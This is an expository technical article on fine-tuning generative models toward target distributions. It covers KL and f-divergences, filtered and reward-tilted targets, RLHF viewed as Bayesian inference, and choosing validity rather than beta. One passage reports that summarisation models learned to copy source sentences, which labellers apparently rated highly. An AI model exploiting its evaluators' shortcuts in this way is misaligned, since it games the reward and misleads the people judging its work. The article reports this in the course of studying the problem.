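# Fine-tuning generative models to match a target distribution

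## What it means to fine-tune a model toward a distribution

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images, music, molecules or other outputs with some randomness. Running it twice on the same request usually gives different results, and some results are far more likely than others. Mathematically, the model is a probability distribution. It gives every possible output a probability, and the probabilities sum to one. Developers first train the model on a very large collection of examples, which produces the base model. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the base model's distribution into a different one.

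Most descriptions of fine-tuning leave out what distribution the model should end up with. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the basic recipe for the technique (RLHF) in three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, train a reward model on human preferences, then optimise the language model by sampling responses and rating them with the reward model. Every run of this recipe changes the model's distribution, but none of the steps specifies what it should become.

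### From next-token probabilities to whole texts

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far. The probability of a complete text y with n tokens is the product of these steps:

a(y) = a(y₁) × a(y₂ | y₁) × … × a(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁) × a(end | y)

The last factor is the probability that the text stops there, which *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (2023) writes out explicitly. A three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, with a 0.8 chance of stopping, has probability 0.072. For two hundred tokens at 0.5 each, the product is roughly 10⁻⁶⁰, so people usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. If there is a prompt, every factor also depends on it, but the formulas below leave it out.

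The probabilities at each step sum to one. Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019) point out in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* that this is enough to make the probabilities of whole texts sum to one as well. Checking this doesn't require adding up the probabilities of all possible texts.

The same formula applies to anything a model generates one piece at a time. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) used one network that generated melodies note by note and another that generated molecules as strings of characters. Image generators, by contrast, usually turn random noise into a picture over many small steps, and the probability of any single picture is hard to compute. They still define a distribution, because some pictures come out more often than others.

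### Choosing the target and getting near it

Fine-tuning a model toward a distribution requires choosing a target distribution and a way to bring the model close to it. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) separated these choices. They first defined the target distribution p with a formula, then trained a model π to approximate it, arguing that this separation makes it easier to see which part of the problem is hard. Such formulas usually multiply the base model's probability by a factor, which can be one for texts that pass a test and zero for the rest (a filtered distribution), or can grow exponentially with a reward (a tilted distribution).

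The formula alone does not give us the model. The multiplied scores no longer sum to one, so we must divide them by the normalising constant Z, which is their sum over all possible texts. Without Z, we can still calculate that one text should be three times as likely as another, but we can't calculate the probability of either. Even if we knew Z, that would not tell us how to draw a sample.

If some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the target distribution p exactly, the choice of training method does not matter in principle. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) note in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* that every divergence in the family they study reaches its minimum at that setting. Even then, some divergences may make the setting easier to find than others. If no setting reproduces p (misspecification), the best reachable model can depend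 strongly on which divergence is used to measure distance from p.

### What plain reward maximisation asks for

Plain reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, Σ π(y) r(y), with the sum running over all outputs y. The standard way of climbing it is the policy gradient, where ∇ is the derivative with respect to the model's parameters:

∇ Σ π(y) R(y) = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇ log π(y)

The identity holds for any reward R that does not depend on the parameters, because ∇π(y) equals π(y) ∇ log π(y). It is useful because the right-hand side is also an average over the model's own outputs. A training step draws some outputs, scores them, and shifts the parameters to make each output more likely in proportion to its score. The score can come from any program or person, since training does not require differentiating it.

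If one text has a higher reward than every other, the optimum puts all the probability on that text. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, stress that this would happen even with perfect exploration and a reward that captured human preferences completely. They argue that a full distribution is useful because it shows how uncertain the model is, and that the single most probable output is often poor, though they concede there is a case for wanting only the best output in tasks such as translation or summarization.

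Plain reward maximisation does not determine a unique distribution when several texts tie for the highest reward. With two such texts, an even split of the probability and a 99-to-1 split give the same expected reward.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, would qualify that. They show that when rewards are zero or one, reinforcement learning does move the model toward a distribution, which is the current model restricted to its successful outputs. But this target changes whenever the model does. The forward KL divergence to it (defined just below) is −log ρ, where ρ is the model's success rate, so it is zero for any model that always succeeds, however narrow its range of outputs. It is more accurate to say that plain reward maximisation does not specify a target distribution in advance.

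### Entropy and the two directions of KL

The entropy of a distribution π, H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y), measures how spread out the distribution is. It is zero when one output has all the probability and log n when n outputs share it equally.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far one distribution lies from another, and its value depends on the order in which one takes them:

Forward KL: KL(p‖π) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / π(y) )

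Reverse KL: KL(π‖p) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / p(y) )

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. Forward KL averages over outputs drawn from the target, while reverse KL averages over outputs drawn from the model.

Suppose a question has two good answers. The target gives each a probability of 0.5, while the model gives 0.99 to one and 0.01 to the other. The target's entropy is 0.69 and the model's is 0.06. The divergences are:

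- Forward: 0.5 × log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61
- Reverse: 0.99 × log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × log(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64

Nearly all of the forward KL comes from the neglected answer, which the target produces half the time and the model almost never produces. Reverse KL gives that answer a weight of only 0.01. If the model's probability for it falls to one in a million, forward KL rises to about 6.2, while reverse KL rises only to 0.69 and can never exceed log 2 in this example. A model can therefore lose half of what the target contains and still have a small reverse KL.

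Suppose the model now gives each good answer a probability of 0.495 and gives the remaining 0.01 to a bad answer that the target rules out. Forward KL penalizes the model for giving too little probability to answers the target produces, and here that shortfall is small, so it is about 0.01. Reverse KL is infinite because it penalizes the model for producing answers the target never does.

Pretraining itself minimizes forward KL. Its usual loss is the cross-entropy −Σ p(y) log π(y), with the training data as p. Huang and colleagues point out that this loss equals the forward KL plus the entropy of the data, which training does not change.

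### The wider family, and pass@k

Both directions of KL belong to the family of f-divergences. Take a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and average it, under the target, over the ratio of the two probabilities:

D_f(π‖p) = Σ p(y) f( π(y) / p(y) )

The ratio is undefined for outputs with p(y) = 0. Go and colleagues therefore add a separate term, the model's total probability on those outputs multiplied by a constant that depends on f. The table gives their generators and constants for four common divergences, along with the values for the model that splits 0.99 to 0.01.

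| Divergence | f(t) | Value in the example | Constant for outputs the target excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −log t | 1.61 | 0 |
| Reverse KL | t log t | 0.64 | infinite |
| Total variation | half the absolute value of 1 − t | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | t log(2t/(t+1)) + log(2/(t+1)) | 0.39 | log 2 |

The values in the third column can't be compared with one another because each divergence has its own scale. The last column is more informative. Forward KL doesn't penalize forbidden outputs directly; they affect it only by taking probability away from permitted ones. A standard language model gives every text nonzero probability, so its reverse KL to any filtered target is infinite from the first step of training. Total variation and Jensen–Shannon penalize such outputs by a finite amount.

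Computing a divergence requires the target's probabilities, which are often unavailable. For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics or programming, researchers often instead report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, averaged over problems. If a single sample is correct with probability c, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − c)ᵏ. If, in the earlier two-answer example, the first answer is right in half of the problems and the second in the other half, the even model and the lopsided one both have a pass@1 of 0.5. At k = 10, the even model reaches 0.999 and the lopsided one about 0.55. Pass@k at large k can therefore detect a loss of variety (mode collapse, in the extreme) that pass@1 misses.

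### Where the idea came from

The practice of penalising a system for departing from its default behaviour began in control theory, the study of how to steer a process toward a goal. In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006), Todorov considered a process that moves randomly between states. A controller can change the probability of each move, but it incurs a penalty equal to the KL divergence of the new probabilities from the original ones. With this penalty, the best control has a simple formula, which multiplies each original probability by a factor that grows exponentially as the expected future penalty from the next state falls, and then renormalises.

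Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, showed that for whole trajectories the entire control problem is to minimise a KL divergence. In one of their examples, a tower of four blocks must move, block by block, to the opposite side of a ring with four positions. The left and right routes are equally good, and the optimal controller gives them equal probability for the first move, whereas an ordinary cost minimiser could pick either one and ignore the other.

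Jaques and colleagues extended this KL control to pretrained neural networks, using rules of music theory as the reward for melodies. Their simplest version added the base model's log-probability to the reward, which makes the optimal policy deterministic. Subtracting the tuned model's full KL divergence from the base model instead also adds the tuned model's entropy to the objective, so the optimal policy spreads probability over multiple outputs.

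*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the same penalty when fine-tuning a 774-million-parameter language model against a reward model trained on human comparisons. This was an early form of what became RLHF. In the style tasks, people were asked to judge only style, and the penalty was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic, so the base model specified part of the desired behavior.

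A separate line of work started from the target distribution. Parshakova and colleagues distinguished reinforcement learning as optimisation, which tends to concentrate probability on a few sequences, from reinforcement learning as sampling, which tries to reproduce a distribution. They kept the form of the policy gradient but replaced the reward with the target's unnormalised score divided by the model's own probability. They ran a small test on random binary strings of length 30 that all contained a fixed pattern. With 500 training strings, the final model produced the pattern on average about 280 times as often as the initial model. With 20,000 strings, the initial model was already good and the advantage disappeared. Khalifa and colleagues applied the approach to GPT-2 and to requirements on the outputs as a whole, such as that half of all generated texts mention a female character.

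Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) connected the two lines of work in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*. They proved that maximising reward with a KL penalty is the same as minimising reverse KL to a tilted distribution. RLHF had therefore already been matching a target distribution, though its users had seldom written that target down.

### Why alignment researchers care

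A written target is useful in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what humans intend, because people can inspect it and argue about it before anyone trains a model on it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley add that it separates two kinds of failure with different remedies. The target may miss what people want, or the model may fail to approximate the target. The summarisation models of Ziegler and colleagues seem to have had the wrong target, which better optimisation would not have fixed. They learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and human labellers rated their summaries very highly, possibly because some labellers used copying as a quick check for accuracy.

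*Conditioning Predictive Models* cites the equivalence, with a caveat, as a reason to think of a tuned model as the base model updated on evidence.

Developers often stop training early, once the model has drifted a set distance. According to that 2023 work, the formal result probably does not cover such implicit penalties, and results of this kind are only suggestive of what happens in practice.

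What people can learn by inspecting a target also depends on its components. Anyone who can read the test can understand a filter that requires code to compile. A tilted distribution also has a short formula, but its reward is usually a neural network trained on the judgments of people who often disagree. Korbak, Perez and Buckley cite agreement rates between labellers of 68% and 72% in two well-known RLHF projects. The penalty strength β is no easier to debate because, according to Korbak and colleagues, it has no clear meaning of its own.

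## Writing down a target by filtering, reward weighting or required averages

Go and colleagues sort the preferences people have about a model's outputs into three kinds. A text either passes or fails a binary preference, such as never containing a curse word. Scalar preferences, such as helpfulness, come as scores. Distributional preferences, such as an even gender balance among the people mentioned, concern all the outputs together, so nobody can check them by looking at one text. Each kind has a standard target formula:

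| Preference | Target, before dividing by Z | What the developer supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | a(y) v(y) | A verifier v that returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail |
| Scalar | a(y) exp(r(y)/β) | A reward r and a penalty strength β |
| Distributional | a(y) exp(λ₁φ₁(y) + … + λₖφₖ(y)) | Features φ and the average value each should have |

A feature is any number that a program can compute from a text, such as 1 if the text mentions a woman and 0 if it doesn't. Developers choose the average they want for each feature, then search for coefficients λ that produce those averages.

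To compare the formulas, suppose a model has four possible answers to a question. One is wrong and has probability 0.5. The other three are correct and have probabilities 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05.

### Filtering

The filtered distribution drops the wrong answer and rescales the rest. The probabilities of the correct answers sum to 0.5, so Z is 0.5, and dividing each probability by Z gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. For a filter, Z is always the base model's validity, the share of its outputs that pass.

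In principle, sampling from a filtered distribution only requires drawing texts from the base model and discarding those that fail the filter. This takes 1/Z attempts per accepted text on average, which is two in the example but can be far more. Khalifa and colleagues spent roughly 48 hours drawing a million sequences from GPT-2, and about 4,600 of them contained the word "amazing".

Multiplying several tests together gives a verifier that requires all of them. In *disco*, a software toolkit for specifying such targets, Kruszewski, Rozen and Dymetman (2023) used two tests for summaries. One required every person, place or organisation named in the summary to appear in the source document, and the other required at least four such names. The first test alone would pass a summary that contained no names.

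Many distributions produce only correct answers, and the reason for preferring the filtered one is that it changes the base model least. We can measure the change by the KL cost KL(q‖a), where q is any candidate distribution. In the example the costs are:

- Filtered distribution: log 2, or about 0.69
- Equal probability for the three correct answers: 0.93
- Only the most common correct answer: 1.20
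- Only the rarest correct answer: 3.00

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof that no fully valid distribution can cost less than the filtered one. Let p be the filtered distribution and q any distribution that produces only passing texts. On passing texts a(y) equals Z p(y), so

KL(q‖a) = Σ q(y) log( q(y) / (Z p(y)) ) = KL(q‖p) + log(1/Z)

The term log(1/Z) is the same for every q, and KL(q‖p) is zero only when q equals p, so the filtered distribution p is the unique minimizer. Its KL divergence from the base model is log(1/Z), which is about 5.4 for the "amazing" filter. Among the distributions that meet a requirement, the one closest to the base model is called the base model's I-projection (information projection) onto that set.

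This result doesn't depend much on measuring distance by KL. The filtered distribution raises the probability of every passing text by the same factor, and because f is convex, this also minimises any other f-divergence from the base model that stays finite. (With total variation, other distributions tie with it.)

Filtering also keeps the correct answers in their original proportions of 6 to 3 to 1, because it raises their probabilities by the same factor. The rarest correct answer only goes from 0.05 to 0.1. This is desirable if there are good reasons for the base model's proportions, but filtering also preserves bad proportions.

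### Reward weighting

The tilted distribution for the same example uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for the wrong one, with β set to 0.5. Tilting multiplies each correct answer's probability by e², about 7.4, and leaves the wrong answer's score at 0.5. The scores are then 0.5, 2.22, 1.11 and 0.37, which become probabilities of 0.12, 0.53, 0.26 and 0.09 when divided by their sum. Validity is now 0.88, and the KL divergence is about 0.33, less than half its value under filtering. The proportions among the correct answers are again 6 to 3 to 1.

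The wrong answer still has a probability of 0.12. A smaller β would reduce that, but at any β above zero the tilted distribution gives some probability to every text the base model can produce. Khalifa and colleagues point out that it therefore never fully meets a requirement that every text pass.

Tilting can also use graded scores, which a filter can't. If one text scores higher than another by some amount d, tilting multiplies their probability ratio by exp(d/β). Two things follow from this:

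- Adding a constant to every reward has no effect, since only differences matter.
- Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means nothing until we know the scale of the rewards. A one-point difference changes the ratio by a factor of 7.4 at β = 0.5 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

The tilted distribution is also an I-projection. Among all distributions with the same average reward, it has the smallest KL divergence from the base model. Keeping validity at 0.88 but splitting that probability equally among the three correct answers would raise the divergence from 0.33 to 0.54.

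Dymetman (2026) notes in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* that physicists know this formula as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, that control theorists and reinforcement learning researchers derived it for their own problems, and that people working on language models then largely rediscovered it.

### Requiring averages

Filtering and tilting both score texts one at a time, which makes it awkward to change proportions. If 7% of the biographies a model writes are about women, filtering for correct grammar would probably leave that share about the same, while filtering for biographies of women would raise it to 100%, even if the target share were lower.

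Khalifa and colleagues require the average of a feature φ(y) to equal a chosen value. For example, if φ(y) is 1 for a biography of a woman and 0 otherwise, requiring an average of 0.5 means that half of the biographies should be about women. Many distributions meet this requirement, and they again choose the one with the lowest KL divergence from the base model. If the base model makes every text equally likely, this is the same as choosing the distribution with the highest entropy, a principle that the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957.

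The solution has the exponential form in the table, as long as some distribution meets all the requirements at once. (No distribution can make 70% of texts exclusively about sport and 70% exclusively about art.) To see why it is the closest, take the logarithm of its ratio to the base model:

log( p(y)/a(y) ) = λ₁φ₁(y) + … + λₖφₖ(y) − log Z

Now average both sides over any distribution q that meets the requirements. The right-hand side depends on q only through the feature averages, which are the same for every such q. So the result is the same number for all of them, including p itself, for which it equals KL(p‖a). This gives

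KL(q‖a) = KL(q‖p) + KL(p‖a)

Any other distribution q that meets the required averages therefore has a larger KL divergence from the original model than p does, by exactly KL(q‖p). Khalifa and colleagues call this the Pythagorean identity because it resembles Pythagoras' theorem, with KL in place of squared length.

If the reward is the only feature and its coefficient is 1/β, the formula gives the tilted distribution, so the same argument proves the claim about tilting. The filtered distribution is a limiting case, because a pass-or-fail feature averages 1 only if every text passes, and no finite coefficient achieves that. When a developer combines strict tests with required averages, the coefficients for the strict tests can grow without bound. Khalifa and colleagues cap them at large finite values, which makes the target slightly inexact.

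Unlike filtering, specifying a target by required averages depends on KL. With KL, the member of an exponential family that best fits a distribution is the one with the same feature averages, and nothing else about the distribution matters. *On Minimum Divergence for Distribution Reconstruction* (2026) considers the corresponding families for other f-divergences and proves that KL is the only one for which matching averages is always enough.

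### Finding the coefficients

Computing a feature's exact average under the target would mean summing over every possible text. Khalifa and colleagues estimate it from base-model samples instead:

1. Draw 20,000 texts from the base model and compute each text's features.
2. For a candidate set of coefficients, give each text the weight exp(λ₁φ₁(y) + … + λₖφₖ(y)).
3. Multiply each text's features by its weight, add them up, and divide by the sum of the weights. The result estimates the feature averages under the target.
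4. Adjust the coefficients by gradient descent until the estimated averages are close to the required ones.

This technique is called self-normalised importance sampling. The weights correct for drawing the texts from the base model rather than the target, and dividing by their sum removes the need to know Z. Changing the coefficients changes only the weights, so the same 20,000 texts can be reused throughout the search.

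In the experiments, 7.4% of the biography model's texts were about women, so a sample of 20,000 would contain about 1,480 biographies of women. With a coefficient of zero, every text has weight 1 and the estimated average is 0.074. With a coefficient of 2.53, each biography of a woman has a weight of about 12.5, while every other text still has weight 1. The biographies of women then have a total weight of about 18,500 and the other texts have a total weight of 18,520, so the estimated average is about one half.

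The method works poorly when the base model rarely produces the feature. GPT-2 used the word "amusing" in about 6 of every 100,000 texts, so a sample of 20,000 would contain it about once, and any estimate would depend on that one text. This did not affect the single-word experiments, because they required the word in every text and a pure filter has no coefficients to fit.

The stopping rule was also loose, ending the search once the squared distance between the estimated and required averages fell below 0.01. With a single feature, that allows an error of up to 0.1, so a share of 41% would satisfy a requirement of 50%. Part of the gap between what a developer requests and what a tuned model does can therefore exist in the target before training starts.

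Kruszewski and colleagues later used a simpler update that minimises the KL divergence from the ideal target to the current candidate. The gradient for each coefficient is its feature's current average minus the required average, so the update raises the coefficient if the feature is too rare. The samples can also come from a model other than the base, which should help with rare features if that model produces them more often.

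An extension of the method to models that respond to prompts uses one set of coefficients for all prompts and matches the averages over the whole collection of prompts. If half of the responses must mention a woman, the model could meet that requirement with 90% on some prompts and 10% on others. Whether that is acceptable depends on why the developer wanted the balance.

Khalifa and colleagues show that developers who want to add a requirement later can start from the existing target. Projecting the base model onto the old requirements, and then projecting the result onto the old and new requirements together, gives the same distribution as projecting the base model onto all of them at once. Khalifa and colleagues also say that the old coefficients can be reused directly, but this isn't true in general.

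In the four-answer example, requiring 80% correct answers gives a coefficient of log 4, about 1.39. If we also require the most common correct answer to have a probability of 0.2, the new target gives 0.2 to the wrong answer and 0.2, 0.45 and 0.15 to the correct ones, whichever route we take. But the coefficient for correctness rises to about 2.01. Making the common answer rarer would lower the total share of correct answers, so the other two need a larger boost to keep that share at 80%. The old coefficients are a sensible starting point for a new search, but they need refitting.

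### Choosing validity instead of β

With a pass-or-fail reward, the search for a coefficient is unnecessary. Write b for the base model's validity and μ for the validity of the tilted distribution. In his paper on binary rewards, Dymetman gives closed formulas that link them to β and to the KL cost:

μ = b exp(1/β) / (1 − b + b exp(1/β))

1/β = log( μ/(1 − μ) ) + log( (1 − b)/b )

KL cost = μ log(μ/b) + (1 − μ) log( (1 − μ)/(1 − b) )

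The odds of passing are the probability of passing divided by the probability of failing. Tilting multiplies these odds by exp(1/β). If the base model's samples pass 10% of the time, the odds are 1 to 9. A validity of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, so the odds must grow by a factor of 81, and 1/β must be log 81, about 4.4. If the base model's samples pass half the time, the odds are even and only need to grow by a factor of 9 to reach the same validity.

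| Base validity | β needed for validity 0.9 | KL cost at validity 0.9 | Validity if β stays at 0.455 | KL cost of full filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 1.76 | 0.50 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.455 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | infinite (no tilting) | 0 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

Dymetman argues from numbers like these that developers should specify the validity they want and compute β from it. A requirement that 90% of outputs pass means the same thing for every base model, but a β of 0.455 can give a validity of 0.50 or 0.99 depending on the base model. An experiment that uses the same β for several base models therefore mixes up how good each model was to begin with and the validity required.

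Specifying the validity rate also shows how far the target must move from the base model, measured by KL divergence. The slope of this divergence with respect to validity is 1/β, and each extra percentage point of validity adds more than the one before. If half of the base model's samples are valid, raising validity from 50% to 88% adds 0.33 to the divergence, and raising it from 88% to 100% adds another 0.36.

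Because the tilted distribution is an I-projection of the base model, it has the lowest KL divergence from the base model of any distribution with the same validity. A developer who finds that divergence too large has to accept a lower validity or start from a better base model.

The main practical difficulty with the conversion is estimating b. Dymetman suggests running the verifier on a batch of base-model samples, which works well when b is 0.1 or 0.5. But if the model is right once in a thousand attempts, a batch of 100 will contain no correct answer about 90% of the time, leaving no usable estimate of b to put in the formula.

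Prompts complicate the proposal further because b varies between them. A set of mathematics problems usually includes some that the base model nearly always solves and some that it rarely solves. A single β of 0.455 would raise the success rate from 10% to 50% on one problem and from 90% to 99% on another. Fixing validity at 0.9 for each problem would require a separate β for each. If the base model already solves a problem 95% of the time, that β would be negative, making correct answers rarer. Dymetman leaves the extension to prompts open. For prompts, it would probably be more sensible to specify a minimum validity than an exact one.

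For graded rewards, each β still corresponds to exactly one average reward and one KL divergence, but there are no closed-form formulas. A developer could find β with the importance-sampling search above, using the reward as the only feature. The argument for interpretability is weaker here because the scale of a learned reward model's scores is arbitrary, so an average score of 3.2 isn't obviously easier to debate than β.

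### What happens as β falls to zero

As β shrinks, the odds of passing grow without limit and the tilted distribution approaches the filtered one. Dymetman proves this in several senses. Every text's probability converges to its filtered value. The total variation distance between the two distributions goes to zero, and so does the forward KL from the filtered distribution to the tilted one, a result he believes is new. Both have simple formulas:

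Total variation = (1 − b) / (1 − b + b exp(1/β))

Forward KL = log( 1 + ((1 − b)/b) exp(−1/β) )

The total variation distance is the probability that the tilted distribution gives to failing texts. In the four-answer example, it is 0.12 at β = 0.5, 0.007 at β = 0.2 and 0.00005 at β = 0.1.

Plain reward maximisation leaves all fully valid distributions tied at an average reward of 1, and subtracting β times the KL divergence breaks the tie. At β = 0.01, the filtered distribution in the example scores 0.9931, an equal split among the correct answers scores 0.9907, and the most common correct answer alone scores 0.9880. The gaps shrink in proportion to β, but the order stays the same for every β > 0. The optimal distributions therefore have a unique limit as β approaches 0, even though the problem at β = 0 has many solutions.

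With graded rewards, the tilted distribution similarly approaches the base model restricted to the texts with the highest reward as β approaches zero. A learned reward model rarely gives two texts exactly the same top score, so this limit usually puts all the probability on one text. A very small β can therefore be a poor choice with a learned reward, even though it can be reasonable with a verifier.

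The convergence does not hold in reverse KL. This divergence, from the tilted distribution to the filtered one, is infinite at every β above zero because the tilted distribution always gives some probability, however small, to failing texts, which the filtered distribution rules out.

Ordinary language models have the same problem because their last step, the softmax, computes each possible token's probability by exponentiating its score and dividing by the total. An exponential is never zero, so no text has zero probability. The reverse KL to the filtered distribution is therefore infinite both for a model with a validity of 0.5 and for one with a validity of 0.999, and a training algorithm can't use it to compare them.

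One way around this is to minimise reverse KL to a tilted distribution with a small β, which is always finite for these models because the tilted distribution gives failing texts some probability too. Another is to keep the filtered distribution as the target and minimise forward KL, which averages only over passing texts and so never divides by zero. If the model could represent any distribution, both methods would produce nearly the same one. Because real models can't, Dymetman argues, lowering β tends to concentrate them on a few correct answers instead of bringing them closer to the filtered distribution.

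## The target implied by each penalty for leaving the base model

RLHF specifies its target indirectly, through a reward and a penalty for moving away from the base model, so a different penalty implies a different target. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use a KL divergence as the penalty.

### Why a KL penalty means matching the tilted distribution

The penalised objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model:

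J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖a)

To find its target, start from the tilted distribution p(y) = a(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Its logarithm is log a(y) + r(y)/β − log Z. Putting this into the definition of reverse KL gives

KL(π‖p) = Σ π(y) [ log π(y) − log a(y) − r(y)/β + log Z ]

The first two terms in the brackets average to KL(π‖a). The next averages to the expected reward divided by β, and log Z is the same for every output:

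KL(π‖p) = KL(π‖a) − (1/β) Σ π(y) r(y) + log Z

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives the identity:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖a) = β [ log Z − KL(π‖p) ]

Z depends on the base model, the reward and β, but not on π, so raising the left-hand side is the same as lowering KL(π‖p). The maximum of the left-hand side is β log Z, and only the tilted distribution p reaches it.

In the earlier example, the base model gives 0.5 to a wrong answer and 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 to three correct ones. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and β = 0.5, four candidate models score as follows:

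- Tilted distribution: 0.717, which is β log Z
- Filtered distribution: 0.653
- Base model, unchanged: 0.500
- Only the most common correct answer: 0.398

The last model is always right but scores lower than the base model, which is right half the time. Its KL divergence from the base model is 1.20, which lowers its score by 0.60.

The identity holds for every π, including models far from the optimum. Real models can represent only some distributions, and Dymetman points out that among these, the one with the highest penalised reward is also the closest to p in reverse KL. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gradients also agree, up to a constant factor. An exact gradient step on the penalised reward is therefore also a step down in reverse KL. The only technical requirement is that Z be finite, which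 is guaranteed if the rewards have an upper limit.

### The base model as prior and the reward as evidence

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole trajectory and notes that the argument is mathematically the same as the one behind variational inference, a standard way of approximating a distribution in Bayesian statistics. Korbak, Perez and Buckley build their account of RLHF on this connection. In Bayesian terms, the base model is the prior, our belief about an output before seeing any evidence. The reward supplies the evidence, and the tilted distribution is the posterior, the updated belief.

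The derivation introduces an event that happens with probability exp(r(y)/β) when the output is y. A probability can't exceed one, so no reward may be above zero. Subtracting a large enough constant from every reward meets this requirement without changing the target.

In the example, subtracting 1 leaves a reward of 0 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. At β = 0.5 the event then has probability 1 for correct answers and e⁻², about 0.135, for wrong ones. We can picture an examiner who accepts every correct answer and mistakenly accepts 13.5% of the wrong ones. A random base-model answer is correct with probability 0.5. Once we learn that the examiner accepted it, the probability becomes

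0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.135) ≈ 0.88

which is the validity of the tilted distribution. The penalty strength β sets how unreliable the examiner is, and the errors vanish as β approaches zero. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes strong penalties in similar terms, as producing a modest update.

The examiner accepts a random base-model answer with probability 0.568, whose logarithm is −0.566. With the shifted rewards, the penalised objective divided by β equals this logarithm minus KL(π‖p), so it can't exceed −0.566. This scaled objective is an evidence lower bound, which variational inference maximises over a chosen family of distributions.

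This reading explains the form of the KL penalty, which otherwise looks like an extra safeguard against incoherent text. It also connects fine-tuning to methods that don't change the model's parameters. For example, a developer could draw answers from the base model and accept each with probability exp(r(y)/β), using the shifted rewards. The accepted answers would follow the tilted distribution exactly, but the developer would have to discard many samples if acceptance is rare.

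Korbak, Perez and Buckley question whether reinforcement learning is the right framework for fine-tuning. Maximising reward without minimising a divergence damages the model. The method of Khalifa and colleagues minimises forward KL, which is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, and gets results comparable to RLHF. Korbak and colleagues infer that the divergence explains RLHF's success. This is good evidence that the penalty matters, but the reward is still needed because it determines which distribution is the target.

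This interpretation also has gaps, some of which its proponents acknowledge. It offers little guidance on choosing β, and it doesn't explain why the average reward in RLHF experiments by Bai and colleagues rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. A learned reward model's score is also seldom the log-probability of any real event, so "evidence" is often only a name for a term in the formula.

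*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) maximises one reward, r₁, under a KL penalty while keeping the average of a second reward, r₂, above a floor. The optimum is again a tilted distribution, with r₁ + λr₂ in place of r. The weight λ is zero if the optimum for r₁ alone already meets the floor, and otherwise just large enough to meet it. In the Bayesian picture, the second reward is a second piece of evidence, and λ sets its weight.

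### What is lost when β is zero

Some recent work on reasoning models drops the KL penalty. Dymetman cites the argument that the penalty is too conservative for long chains of reasoning. This argument has some merit. If the base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the tilted distribution at β = 0.5 solves it only 0.7% of the time. But lowering β to 0.11 would raise that to 90%, so hard problems alone are a reason to shrink the penalty, not to remove it.

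At β = 0, the base model disappears from the objective, and the tilted distribution is undefined because its formula divides by β. With a pass-or-fail reward, all distributions that produce only valid outputs then score equally. The base model affects the result only as the starting point for training.

Huang and colleagues show that an ideal update, one that raises the reward while staying close to the current model, preserves the relative probabilities of correct answers. A long series of such updates from the base model would therefore approach the filtered distribution without any fixed penalty. Real training estimates each update from a limited number of samples, so the proportions shift by chance. Suppose the proportions of three correct answers move from 6:3:1 to 7:2:1. With a penalty for leaving the base model, the original split still scores higher, and later updates tend to restore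 it. Without the penalty, both splits score the same, so later updates don't tend to restore the original and the errors can accumulate.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the stronger claim that maximising expected reward itself creates pressure toward collapse, and that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure. If a single output has the highest reward, the claim follows, because always producing that output maximises expected reward. When several outputs tie for the highest reward, any distribution over them is optimal, so the claim has to rest on how training shifts probability among them.

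### The optimum for any f-divergence penalty

The same approach works when we replace KL(π‖a) with another penalty of the form D_f(π‖a) = Σ a(y) f(π(y)/a(y)). The ratio t = π(y)/a(y) is the factor by which tuning has multiplied the probability of output y.

Giving output y a little more probability adds r(y) per unit to the average reward and β f'(t) to the penalty, where f' is the slope of f. At the optimum, the net gain r(y) − β f'(t) must be equal for all outputs that keep some probability. If it weren't, moving probability from an output with a lower net gain to one with a higher net gain would improve the objective. Calling the common value λ and solving for t gives

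π(y) = a(y) × (f')⁻¹( (r(y) − λ)/β )

Here (f')⁻¹ takes a slope and returns the ratio t at which f has that slope, and λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Because f is convex, its slope increases with t, so an output with a higher reward gets a larger factor.

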